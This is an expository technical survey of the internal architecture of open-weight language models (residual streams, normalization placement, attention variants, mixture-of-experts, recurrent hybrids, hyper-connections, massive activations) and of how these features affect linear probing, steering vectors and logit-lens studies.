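# The internal structure of open-weight language models and its use in probing and steering studies

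## The parts of a language model that probes and steering vectors use

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the well-known families come from companies: Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, and Kimi from Moonshot AI. OLMo and Pythia come from two non-profit research groups, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and can change them during a run. Much of this work relies on two simple techniques. A linear probe predicts some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from the recorded activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the output.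 The results of both depend on the model's internal layout, which differs from family to family.

### One token's path through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Almost all the families above are decoder-only transformers, which start by looking up a vector for each input token in a table called the embedding matrix. The number of coordinates in that vector is the model's hidden width. OLMo-2-7B, the main model in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), has a hidden width of 4,096 and 32 layers, so it updates the 4,096 numbers at each token position 32 times.

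That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that most later work has adopted: a running total that every layer reads and adds to. A layer normally has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. At each position it gathers material from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. In short form, with h(l) for the stream that enters layer l:

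h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

The short form hides an order of events. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the feed-forward part reads the stream with the attention output already in it. The short form also leaves out normalization, a rescaling step that keeps training stable. Early transformers normalized the output of each block, while modern ones generally normalize before it, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. With that step in place, a standard layer computes

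m = h(l) + Attn(norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = m + FF(norm(m))

The two equations normalize the copy of the stream that each part receives, not the stream itself, so the stream's length can grow from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, or unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Model families differ in where they normalize and in what they use for the attention and feed-forward parts, but they all have the additive stream.

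Because every step is an addition, the stream at the end of OLMo-2-7B is the embedding plus 64 outputs, two from each layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. They also argue that no coordinate of the stream is special, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the output unchanged. A property of the text may therefore lie along any direction, which is why probes use directions rather than single coordinates. This argument is only about what the architecture permits, and training can still make particular coordinates special.

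Position matters as much as depth. When a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, the model computes its answer from the stream at the last position. Information about the text can therefore reach the answer only through the positions after the text, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*.

A layer number doesn't fully specify the site of a measurement, which is the exact point in the computation where researchers read or change an activation. A single layer has several sites, so two studies that both report layer 20 may have measured different vectors. The sites are the stream before attention, the stream between attention and the feed-forward part, the stream at the end of the layer, and the output of either part before the model adds it to the stream. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes separate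 readings just before attention and just before the feed-forward part of the same layer.

### Probe, steering vector and logit lens

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activation vector h at one site, and fits the weights w and the constant b so that the score w · h + b predicts the labels. The model's own parameters stay fixed. A positive score means yes for a yes-or-no property, while for a quantity the score is the predicted value.

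The most common steering vector is a difference of averages. The researcher takes one set of prompts that show a behaviour and a contrasting set that do not, averages the activations in each set at the same site, and subtracts:

v = (average on the first set) − (average on the second set)

During a later run, the intervention replaces h with h′ = h + αv, the form given in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). Here α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. When no matched contrasting prompts exist, a common substitute is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the difference at layer 40, scales it to unit length, and adds αv at that layer at every token position. The model always picks the most probable next token, so any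 difference between two outputs comes from α alone, and a run with α = 0 serves as a control. The same vector can give different results at different layers and values of α.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the stream at an intermediate layer and sends it straight to the end of the model, through the final normalization, the output matrix and the softmax:

probabilities after layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l+1)))

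Here W_U is the output matrix and h(l+1) is the stream as it leaves layer l. At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, confirms this for every prompt. In that study's 28-layer model (the layers are numbered from 0), the target word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21, and differences between the conditions appeared only in layers 22 to 27. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that the lens also works on the attention and feed-forward outputs before the model adds them to the stream.

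The logit lens relies on middle layers already holding information in the format the output matrix uses. On the older model GPT-Neo-2.7B, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but a version with a separately learned correction for each layer did. When the logit lens shows nothing interpretable, the information may therefore be present in a different format.

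### A worked example in three dimensions

Take a model with a hidden width of three. Two positive film reviews give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0) at some site, and two negative reviews give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so the mean difference is

v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 2) = (3, 0, −1)

The second coordinate varies among the negative reviews, but it has the same average in both sets and drops out.

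A probe can use the coordinates of v as its weights, with the constant b chosen so that the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1, 1.5), scores zero. The weighted sum there is 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, so b = −6 and the score is 3h₁ − h₃ − 6. The probe classifies all four reviews correctly. A new review with the activation (2, 3, 1) scores −1, which is weakly negative. Adding v with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.5, 3, 0.5).

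| Activation | Vector | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of positive reviews | (4, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Average of negative reviews | (1, 1, 2) | −5 |
| New review | (2, 3, 1) | −1 |
| New review after adding 0.5v | (3.5, 3, 0.5) | 4 |

The score rose by 5 because adding αv always raises the score of a probe with weights v by α times the squared length of v, here 0.5 × 10. The increase is therefore not evidence that the model now treats the review as positive, which only the model's output can show.

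### Why a decodable property need not be a used one

Suppose the next layer of the toy model reads only the second coordinate of the stream. The probe still sorts the reviews perfectly, so sentiment can be decoded at this site. But the layer does not use it, and its input from the new review is 3 both before and after steering.

Normalization changes the layer's input even in this case. With RMSNorm and learned scales of 1, the layer receives 1.39 before steering and 1.12 after it, because RMSNorm divides the longer vector by a larger number. An added vector therefore slightly weakens everything else in the stream, even when no later part reads its direction.

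Real models can carry information they don't use. Barez and colleagues mention remnants of earlier processing that no later layer uses, and properties that merely correlate with the labelled one. A direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model from Google. In the simplest case, removal means subtracting from h its component along the probe's weights. For the new review that component is 0.5v, which leaves (0.5, 3, 1.5), and after this subtraction every review gets the same score from the probe. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the model's task. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence than changed behaviour, however, because the model may hold a second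 copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn.

More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and decomposed an existing truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 directions on each list had only 12 in common. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The experiment covered a single model on a single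 task, but the ordering of these effects held across five random seeds and on held-out data.

A model can also answer poorly even when a probe can decode the correct answer from it. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes decoded the truth at or near ceiling accuracy in every model, so the probe results alone showed almost no difference between the two versions. But several of the base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

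A probe can also fail on activations that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the predicted count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the same image positions, but changing the activations there had no effect on the prediction.

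A good probe direction may therefore be a poor steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions between the mean difference and a version adjusted for how the activations vary. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A plausible reason is that a probe gains accuracy by discounting directions that vary for unrelated reasons, while the model's later layers do not necessarily discount them.

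Probes are still useful when decodable information is enough, as it may be for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. For claims about how the model reaches its answers, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses requires an intervention.

### Open-weight and fully open releases

All these procedures require access to a model's internals while it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its classification of releases that developers of closed-weight models offer only an interface to the finished system. Such an interface ordinarily accepts text and returns text, so an outside researcher cannot use it to record the residual stream or add a vector to it.

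Researchers download a checkpoint, which is one specific set of saved parameters. A base model is a checkpoint after pretraining only, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, often in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in direct preference optimization, it learns to prefer the better of two answers. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four for OLMo-2-7B, from the base model through two intermediate stages to the final Instruct version, and identifies each by a snapshot hash, a fingerprint of the exact files. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, supervised fine-tuning accounted for a change in how the models judged whether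 a human or an AI had written a text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most downloadable models "open-weight", though people often describe them as open source, because their developers keep back the training code and data. It gives the example of Llama, for which Meta supplies the parameters and the code to run them, under a restrictive licence, but not the training code. A fully open release also includes the training code and data. The Allen Institute has published OLMo's pretraining data, training and evaluation code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a public collection of text, and also released intermediate checkpoints.

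Training data and intermediate checkpoints let researchers study probing and steering questions that they can't answer from the final parameters alone. They can search the data to check whether a probe's test sentences were in the training text. *Instella* (2025), which presents a fully open model with three billion parameters, lists this kind of contamination check among the things that undisclosed data makes difficult. Researchers can also use the checkpoints to study when a direction first appeared, though few model families allow this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which required large models with closely spaced pretraining checkpoints, uses OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project, with about 20 checkpoints from each.

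Fully open models have usually been weaker than open-weight ones of the same size, but the gap has narrowed. *Instella* reports that earlier fully open models of its size were well behind on hard benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model performs close to Qwen3 32B, despite training on roughly a sixth as many tokens.

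## What the published configurations of open-weight models show

An open-weight release comes with a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to rebuild the network before loading the parameters. The file gives the hidden width and the number of layers, attention heads and any experts. It also identifies the code that runs the model, which determines details the file may omit, such as where the model normalizes activations. A researcher can learn from the file and the code which sites a model has and the shape of the activations at each site.

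The table lists eleven checkpoints in rough order of release. The widths and layer counts for the Qwen models come from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's collection of sparse autoencoders. Those for DeepSeek come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Kimi from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The Gemma 4 values come from Google's configuration file, as reported in Sebastian Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The remaining values come from the developers' published configurations.

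| Checkpoint | Year | Layers | Hidden width | Attention | Normalization | Feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | 32 | 4,096 | Separate keys and values per head | Before | Dense |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 32 | 4,096 | Grouped-query | Before | Dense |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2024 | 32 | 4,096 | Separate keys and values per head | After | Dense |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 62 | 5,376 | Grouped-query, mostly sliding-window | Before and after | Dense |
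| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 36 | 4,096 | Grouped-query | Before | Dense |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 24 | 2,880 | Grouped-query, half sliding-window | Before | 4 of 32 experts |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 64 | 5,120 | Hybrid of recurrent and attention layers | Before | Dense |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 60 | 5,376 | Grouped-query, mostly sliding-window | Before and after | Dense |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 43 | 4 streams of 4,096 | Compressed | Before | 6 of 256 experts, plus 1 shared |
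| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 61 | 4 streams of 7,168 | Compressed | Before | 6 of 384 experts, plus 1 shared |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | Hybrid: 69 recurrent, 24 attention | Before | 16 of 896 experts, plus 2 shared |

Models with the same hidden width can differ greatly in total size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but each of its streams is as wide as the stream of Llama-3.1-8B. Matching widths also don't make a probe transferable between models, because what each direction represents depends on the model's training. Layer numbers aren't directly comparable either. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% of the way through Kimi K3, so studies that compare models often report relative depth instead.

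### Normalization before or after a block

Llama, Qwen3 and gpt-oss use the standard layer described earlier, h + F(norm(h)), where F is either the attention or the feed-forward part. RMSNorm gives practically the same result for h and 10h, so F receives the direction of the stream without its length. Adding a vector of length 10 can turn a stream of length 20 a long way, but it barely turns one of length 1,000. The effect depends on the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream (the residual norm). The same α can therefore be strong at one layer and negligible at another.

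OLMo 2 normalizes after each part, as Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) notes in a correction to its diagram of the model:

h + norm(F(h))

The part now receives the stream at full length, and the normalization controls the size of what the part adds to it. If the learned scales are all 1, a normalized vector of 4,096 coordinates always has length 64, the square root of 4,096. A long steering vector no longer shrinks the rest of the part's input, but if it dominates the part's output, the normalization shrinks everything else in that output. People also use "post-norm" for the older transformer design, which computes norm(h + F(h)) and so rescales the whole stream rather than only the part's output.

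Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 normalize both the input and the output of each part, so the update is h + norm(F(norm(h))). In Gemma and OLMo 2, "attention output" can mean the vector before or after the output normalization. Only the normalized vector is added to the stream, so it is the one to use when applying the logit lens to a single part.

Pythia and GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, use an older operation called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. If a steering vector adds the same number to every coordinate, LayerNorm removes it completely, while RMSNorm doesn't. Pythia also runs its two parts side by side:

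h + Attn(norm₁(h)) + FF(norm₂(h))

The feed-forward part here never receives the attention output of its own layer, and the site between the two parts does not exist.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each available token. The score is q · k / √d, where d is the number of coordinates in q and k. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

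Qwen3, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 normalize queries and keys before comparing them. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, describes the version in recent Qwen models, which applies RMSNorm to each head's query and key. In a head with 128 coordinates and learned scales of 1, this keeps every score between about −11.3 and 11.3. An intervention can still redirect attention by changing the direction of a query or key, but making one longer has no effect. This normalization matters especially in OLMo 2, where attention reads the unnormalized residual stream and a longer residual vector would otherwise sharpen the attention weights. DeepSeek also normalizes queries and keys, to stop the scores from growing without limit during training.

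In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Editing a value vector therefore affects all four heads. The value vectors at one token hold only 1,024 numbers in total, compared with 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B or OLMo-2-7B. Researchers can still intervene on a single head by changing its query, attention weights or output, which are separate for each head.

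In newer models, attention heads share more of their keys and values. Raschka reports that the full-attention layers of Gemma 4 31B have four key-value heads and use the same vectors as keys and values. Editing these vectors to change where a head attends therefore also changes what it copies. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 64 query heads share a single entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. Kimi K3's attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which derives the keys and values of all 96 heads from one compressed vector.

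Attention weights also reveal less about what a head does than they used to. gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned term to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can sum to almost zero. Recent Qwen models and Kimi K3 instead multiply the attention output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token, so a head can attend strongly to a token and pass on almost nothing. Gating can also change the attention pattern. In an experiment cited by *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with gating.

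### Shared input and output embeddings

Gemma, GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen3 models use one table both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have separate tables. This difference affects the logit lens most in early layers. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the input token's embedding. With a shared table, the lens scores the input token by multiplying that embedding by itself, which tends to produce a high score. An early reading in such a model may therefore reflect the input token rather than a prediction of the next one.

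One simple way to steer a model toward a word is to add that word's row of the output matrix to the residual stream. If the model uses the same table for input and output, that row is also the word's input embedding, so the intervention may act partly as if the word had appeared in the prompt.

### Sliding windows and compressed attention

Gemma 4 31B repeats a pattern of five sliding-window layers and one full-attention layer. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Information from further back reaches the last position either through one of the ten full-attention layers or in several shorter steps through sliding-window layers. Probe accuracy for a fact that far back can therefore jump at a full-attention layer. Testing only every sixth layer can mislead because it always samples the same type of layer.

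When a prompt is shorter than the attention window, the local layers of Gemma 4 can attend to every earlier token, just as the global layers can. Half of the layers in gpt-oss-20b have a window of only 128 tokens, which an ordinary system prompt can exceed.

DeepSeek-V4 compresses its record of past tokens. Some of its layers store one entry for every four tokens, each a weighted blend of up to eight neighbouring tokens. Others store one entry for every 128 tokens. An additional branch keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. A researcher who changes the activation of one distant token therefore changes a fraction of a blended entry, and the attention weights on that entry can't be attributed to any single token.

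The more lightly compressed layers also select which entries to read. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each query reads the 512 highest-scoring entries, which cover about 2,048 tokens. On longer prompts, a small increase in steering strength can replace one selected entry with another, so the output may change abruptly. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a similar selection step in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026. The new model keeps all 69 of K3's recurrent layers, but its other 24 layers select up to 2,048 positions for each query.

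### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward block with many smaller ones. A router scores these experts for each token, and the layer combines the outputs of the best few:

FF(x) = shared(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

Here E₁ to E_k are the selected experts and g₁ to g_k are their weights. In models with a shared expert, that expert runs on every token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B selects eight of 128 experts and adds one shared expert, so it uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters on each token.

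In a mixture-of-experts model, probes and steering vectors on the residual stream work as they do in a dense model, because every token still has a stream of the full width. However, adding a steering vector v scaled by α can change which experts the router selects, so two nearby values of α may send a token through different experts. Researchers can check for this by recording the selected experts with and without the vector.

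Activations inside an expert are harder to study because most tokens never pass through it. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 routed experts for each token, so 10,000 tokens give about 179 activations per expert if the router spreads them evenly. A rarely selected expert may have too few for a reliable probe. *Kimi K3*, an explanation by the developers of SGLang, which is software for running language models, adds that K3's router computes its scores from the full 7,168 numbers, but its routed experts work on a compressed copy of 3,584. This compression must discard at least half of the directions. A steering vector along a discarded direction can still influence the router, the shared experts and the attention part, but it doesn't reach the routed experts.

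DeepSeek-V4 has another exception in its first three layers, where a fixed rule selects the experts based on the input token's identity. No change to the residual stream can affect which experts run in those layers.

### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

A hybrid model replaces many of its attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it token by token, whereas an attention layer stores a key and value for every past token. Kimi K3 uses a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention, and recent Qwen models use the related Gated DeltaNet. *Millie 2* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, as twelve repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one sparse-attention layer.

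The memory is a matrix S for each head. At each token, the layer first shrinks the old contents by a decay factor. It then retrieves what S holds for the current key and moves that result part of the way towards the new value:

new result = (1 − β) × old result + β × new value

Suppose the memory S returns 1 for some key, the decay factor is 0.8, the new value is 4 and β is 0.5. Decay reduces the old result to 0.8, and the updated memory returns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.4. If β were 1, the new value would completely replace the old one and the memory would return 4.

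In a recurrent layer, S merges the contributions of all the tokens so far, so removing one token's contribution means rerunning the layer from that token on. With ordinary attention, a researcher can delete one token's key and value and observe the effect. A steering vector added at a single token also changes S, which affects how the layer processes later tokens after the intervention has stopped.

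Each Kimi Delta Attention layer in K3 has 96 heads, each with a 128 by 128 memory matrix, so the layer's memory holds about 1.57 million numbers. The residual stream holds only 7,168 per token. A probe on the stream can detect only the part of the memory that the layer has retrieved for the current token, so the memory may still hold information that the probe doesn't find.

Attention patterns exist only in the remaining attention layers, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* places at layers 4, 8 and so on up to 92, and at layer 93. Steifer gives a theoretical reason to expect the two types of layer to do different work. In a made-up task, a model must recall one bit from a list and combine it with the parity of the whole list (whether the number of ones is odd or even). A small hybrid can solve this without intermediate text, using a recurrent layer to track the parity and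 two attention layers to find the bit. The proof covers only what such networks can compute, so measurements are needed to tell whether trained hybrids divide their work this way.

### Hyper-connections: several parallel streams

All the designs above leave a single residual stream in place. DeepSeek-V4 replaces it with four, using a method from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Write X for a table with four rows, each row a stream of the full hidden width. The update is

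X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

A holds four weights that combine the streams into one input for F, and C holds four that distribute F's output back to the streams. B mixes the streams with one another. All three depend partly on the current contents of X. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the four streams together hold 28,672 numbers per token, four times the hidden width of 7,168 listed in the report.

In an earlier version of hyper-connections, B could be any matrix, and repeated mixing made training unstable. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing steps could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. They therefore require B to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the sum of the four streams unchanged, which is useful for probing. Each layer still adds its output, multiplied by the total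 of the weights in C, to that sum.

The layer reads A X, a weighted combination of the streams, rather than their plain sum. This breaks the assumption that each token has one vector to read or steer. With A fixed at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5), adding v to the first stream changes the layer's input by 0.9v, adding it to the second changes the input by 0.1v, and adding it to all four changes the input by 2v. The weights vary with the token and the layer, and adding v can also change them. Researchers have to report which streams they used, and a logit lens needs a rule for combining them.

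The streams can also differ in importance. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. Holding the mixing weights fixed, they set two streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the output this repaired. When streams 1 and 3 were set to zero, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%, even though the two held similar activations. A probe might therefore work equally well on two streams that affect the output unequally. The model was small and weak, passing a check of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so DeepSeek's models may use their streams differently.

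### Attention residuals: a stream that starts again

Kimi K3 changes the running sum in another way. Its 93 layers form seven blocks of 12 and a last block of nine. Within a block, outputs add up as usual. At the start of the next block the model stores the total and, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, resets the running sum to zero. Each layer then takes as its input a weighted average of the embedding, the stored block totals and the current partial sum:

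input = w₀b₀ + w₁b₁ + … + w_pp

Here b₀ is the embedding, b₁ and later terms are the totals of the finished blocks, and p is the partial sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for the weights. Each layer compares its own learned query with a normalized copy of every source and applies a softmax, so the weights sum to 1. The method is called Attention Residuals, and K3 uses the block version.

The assumption that the stream at a given layer contains everything earlier layers have written does not hold for K3. When layer 30 begins, the partial sum holds only the outputs of layers 25 to 29, and two stored totals hold the outputs of the first 24 layers. A probe or logit lens on the partial sum therefore misses the outputs of those 24 layers, while a probe on the layer's input gets a mixture specific to that layer.

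For steering, the choice between these two sites determines how long the added vector lasts. In a standard transformer, a vector v added to a layer's input stays in the stream for the layers above. In K3 the weighted average is temporary, so a vector added there acts directly on only one layer. A vector added to the partial sum remains in that sum and then in the stored block total, but every later layer applies its own weight to them. A layer that gives the block total a weight of 0.05 receives 0.05v, while a layer that gives it a weight of 0.5 receives 0.5v. The added vector can also change these weights. A single value of α therefore describes the intervention less fully in K3 than in Llama.

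### Per-layer embeddings and looped models

In an ordinary transformer, a token's identity enters once, through the embedding before the first layer. The small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, supply it again at every layer through an additional, narrower embedding specific to that layer. The model scales this embedding with a gate computed from the residual stream, expands it to the hidden width and adds it to the stream.

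This undermines experiments that remove or replace information. If a researcher erases a token's identity from the stream at layer 10, the next layer's embedding can restore some of it. If the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different prompt, the later layers still receive embeddings for the original token, so a clean replacement has to change both the activation and those embeddings. A probe that finds a property of the current word at a late layer may also be detecting information that a late embedding just added, rather than information carried up from the first layers.

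E2B and E4B also have some later layers that reuse keys and values computed in earlier layers. A vector added after these keys and values are computed cannot change them, so it can reach later tokens only through layers that compute new ones.

In a looped model, a layer number does not identify a single site, because the residual stream passes through the same layers several times. Looping makes the network effectively deeper without adding parameters. One example is ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which Raschka's changelog lists under September 2026. The activation after layer 20 differs on each pass, so a probe trained on one pass may fail on the next. Code that adds a steering vector whenever layer 20 runs will add it on every pass, several times instead of once. A study of a looped model has to report the pass along with the layer.

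### Releases in the second half of 2026

The altered residual stream has spread beyond the two models that made it prominent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has four streams, and Fireworks' Ember-1 inherits K3's architecture, including its attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from November, describes a 48-layer model that combines attention residuals with 36 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 12 full-attention layers. DeepSeek's September model keeps hyper-connections and, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), divides its 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. Code written for a single additive stream may still run on some of these models and return a vector of the expected length, so researchers need to check what that vector contains.

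### What a configuration cannot show

A configuration describes the operations a model can perform, but the trained parameters determine which of them matter, so two models with almost the same layout can behave very differently. Gemma 4 31B has the same hidden width and basic block as Gemma 3 27B, but Google reports that it scored 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.4 for the older model. Raschka suspects that training data and methods account for much of the improvement. Google published no experiment that separates the causes, however, and the newer model could also use a thinking mode. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model usually have the same architecture, so one can learn almost nothing from their configurations about how post-training changed a direction inside them.

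A configuration also doesn't give the residual norm at any layer, which a researcher needs to set the relative strength of a steering vector. When the Qwen team trained its sparse autoencoders, it had to discard activations with extreme norms, which occurred most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. A researcher could not have predicted this from the configuration files of those two models.

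## Measurements of activations inside released models

A model's configuration doesn't include its residual norms, so researchers measure them by running text through the model and recording the residual stream at each layer. In most model families, a few of the recorded values are far larger than the rest. In Qwen3-8B, one token's vector has a median coordinate of about 3 and a largest coordinate of 17,664. Researchers usually call a coordinate a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of its token. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token of a text and sometimes at punctuation, in the same few coordinates each time. They distort many of the averages that probing and steering studies depend on.

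### How massive activations form

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. The affected coordinates start at ordinary values and jump within one or two early feed-forward parts. The jump comes in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The values stay high through the middle of the network because the layers there add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more late blocks then cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

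The jump comes from the way modern feed-forward parts multiply two linear functions of their input:

FF(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) × W_up x)

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens in question, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU had little effect, so each output coordinate is close to a quadratic function of x. In the affected coordinates, a single direction s dominates that function:

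output ≈ λ (s · x)²

Here s has length 1, and λ is a constant that is unusually large for these coordinates. A normalized input of length 64 gives an output of 4,096λ if it points exactly along s, but only 41λ if its cosine to s is 0.1. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they jump together and in almost fixed proportions.

The first token triggers the jump because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and this function turns almost any token towards s. When Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, about 99.8% in Llama 3 8B and 99.9% in Qwen3-8B developed massive activations, and most of the exceptions were rare characters. Full stops and newlines can also develop them, because early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

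An intervention in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) supports this account of the origin. Delisle and Tan found the direction along which the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary most, and removed it from the output of one early feed-forward part. The model's loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.76 expected from random guessing among its 128,256 tokens. Removing a random direction instead left the loss at 2.60. Putting the original direction back at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, so the earlier layers must already have depended on it. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar result. But in Gemma-2-2B, removing the direction from either of the two feed-forward parts that contributed most to it did no damage.

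### From massive activations to attention sinks

Normalization turns these long and very different vectors into almost the same input. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates with the values 3,000 and −1,500 in two places and 1 everywhere else. Its root mean square is about 52.4, so RMSNorm changes the values to 57.2, −28.6 and 0.019. If another token has 6,000 and −3,000 in the same two places and 1 everywhere else, its values become 57.2, −28.6 and 0.010. The later layers therefore receive nearly identical vectors from the two tokens, with the other 4,094 coordinates close to zero. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens after the jump.

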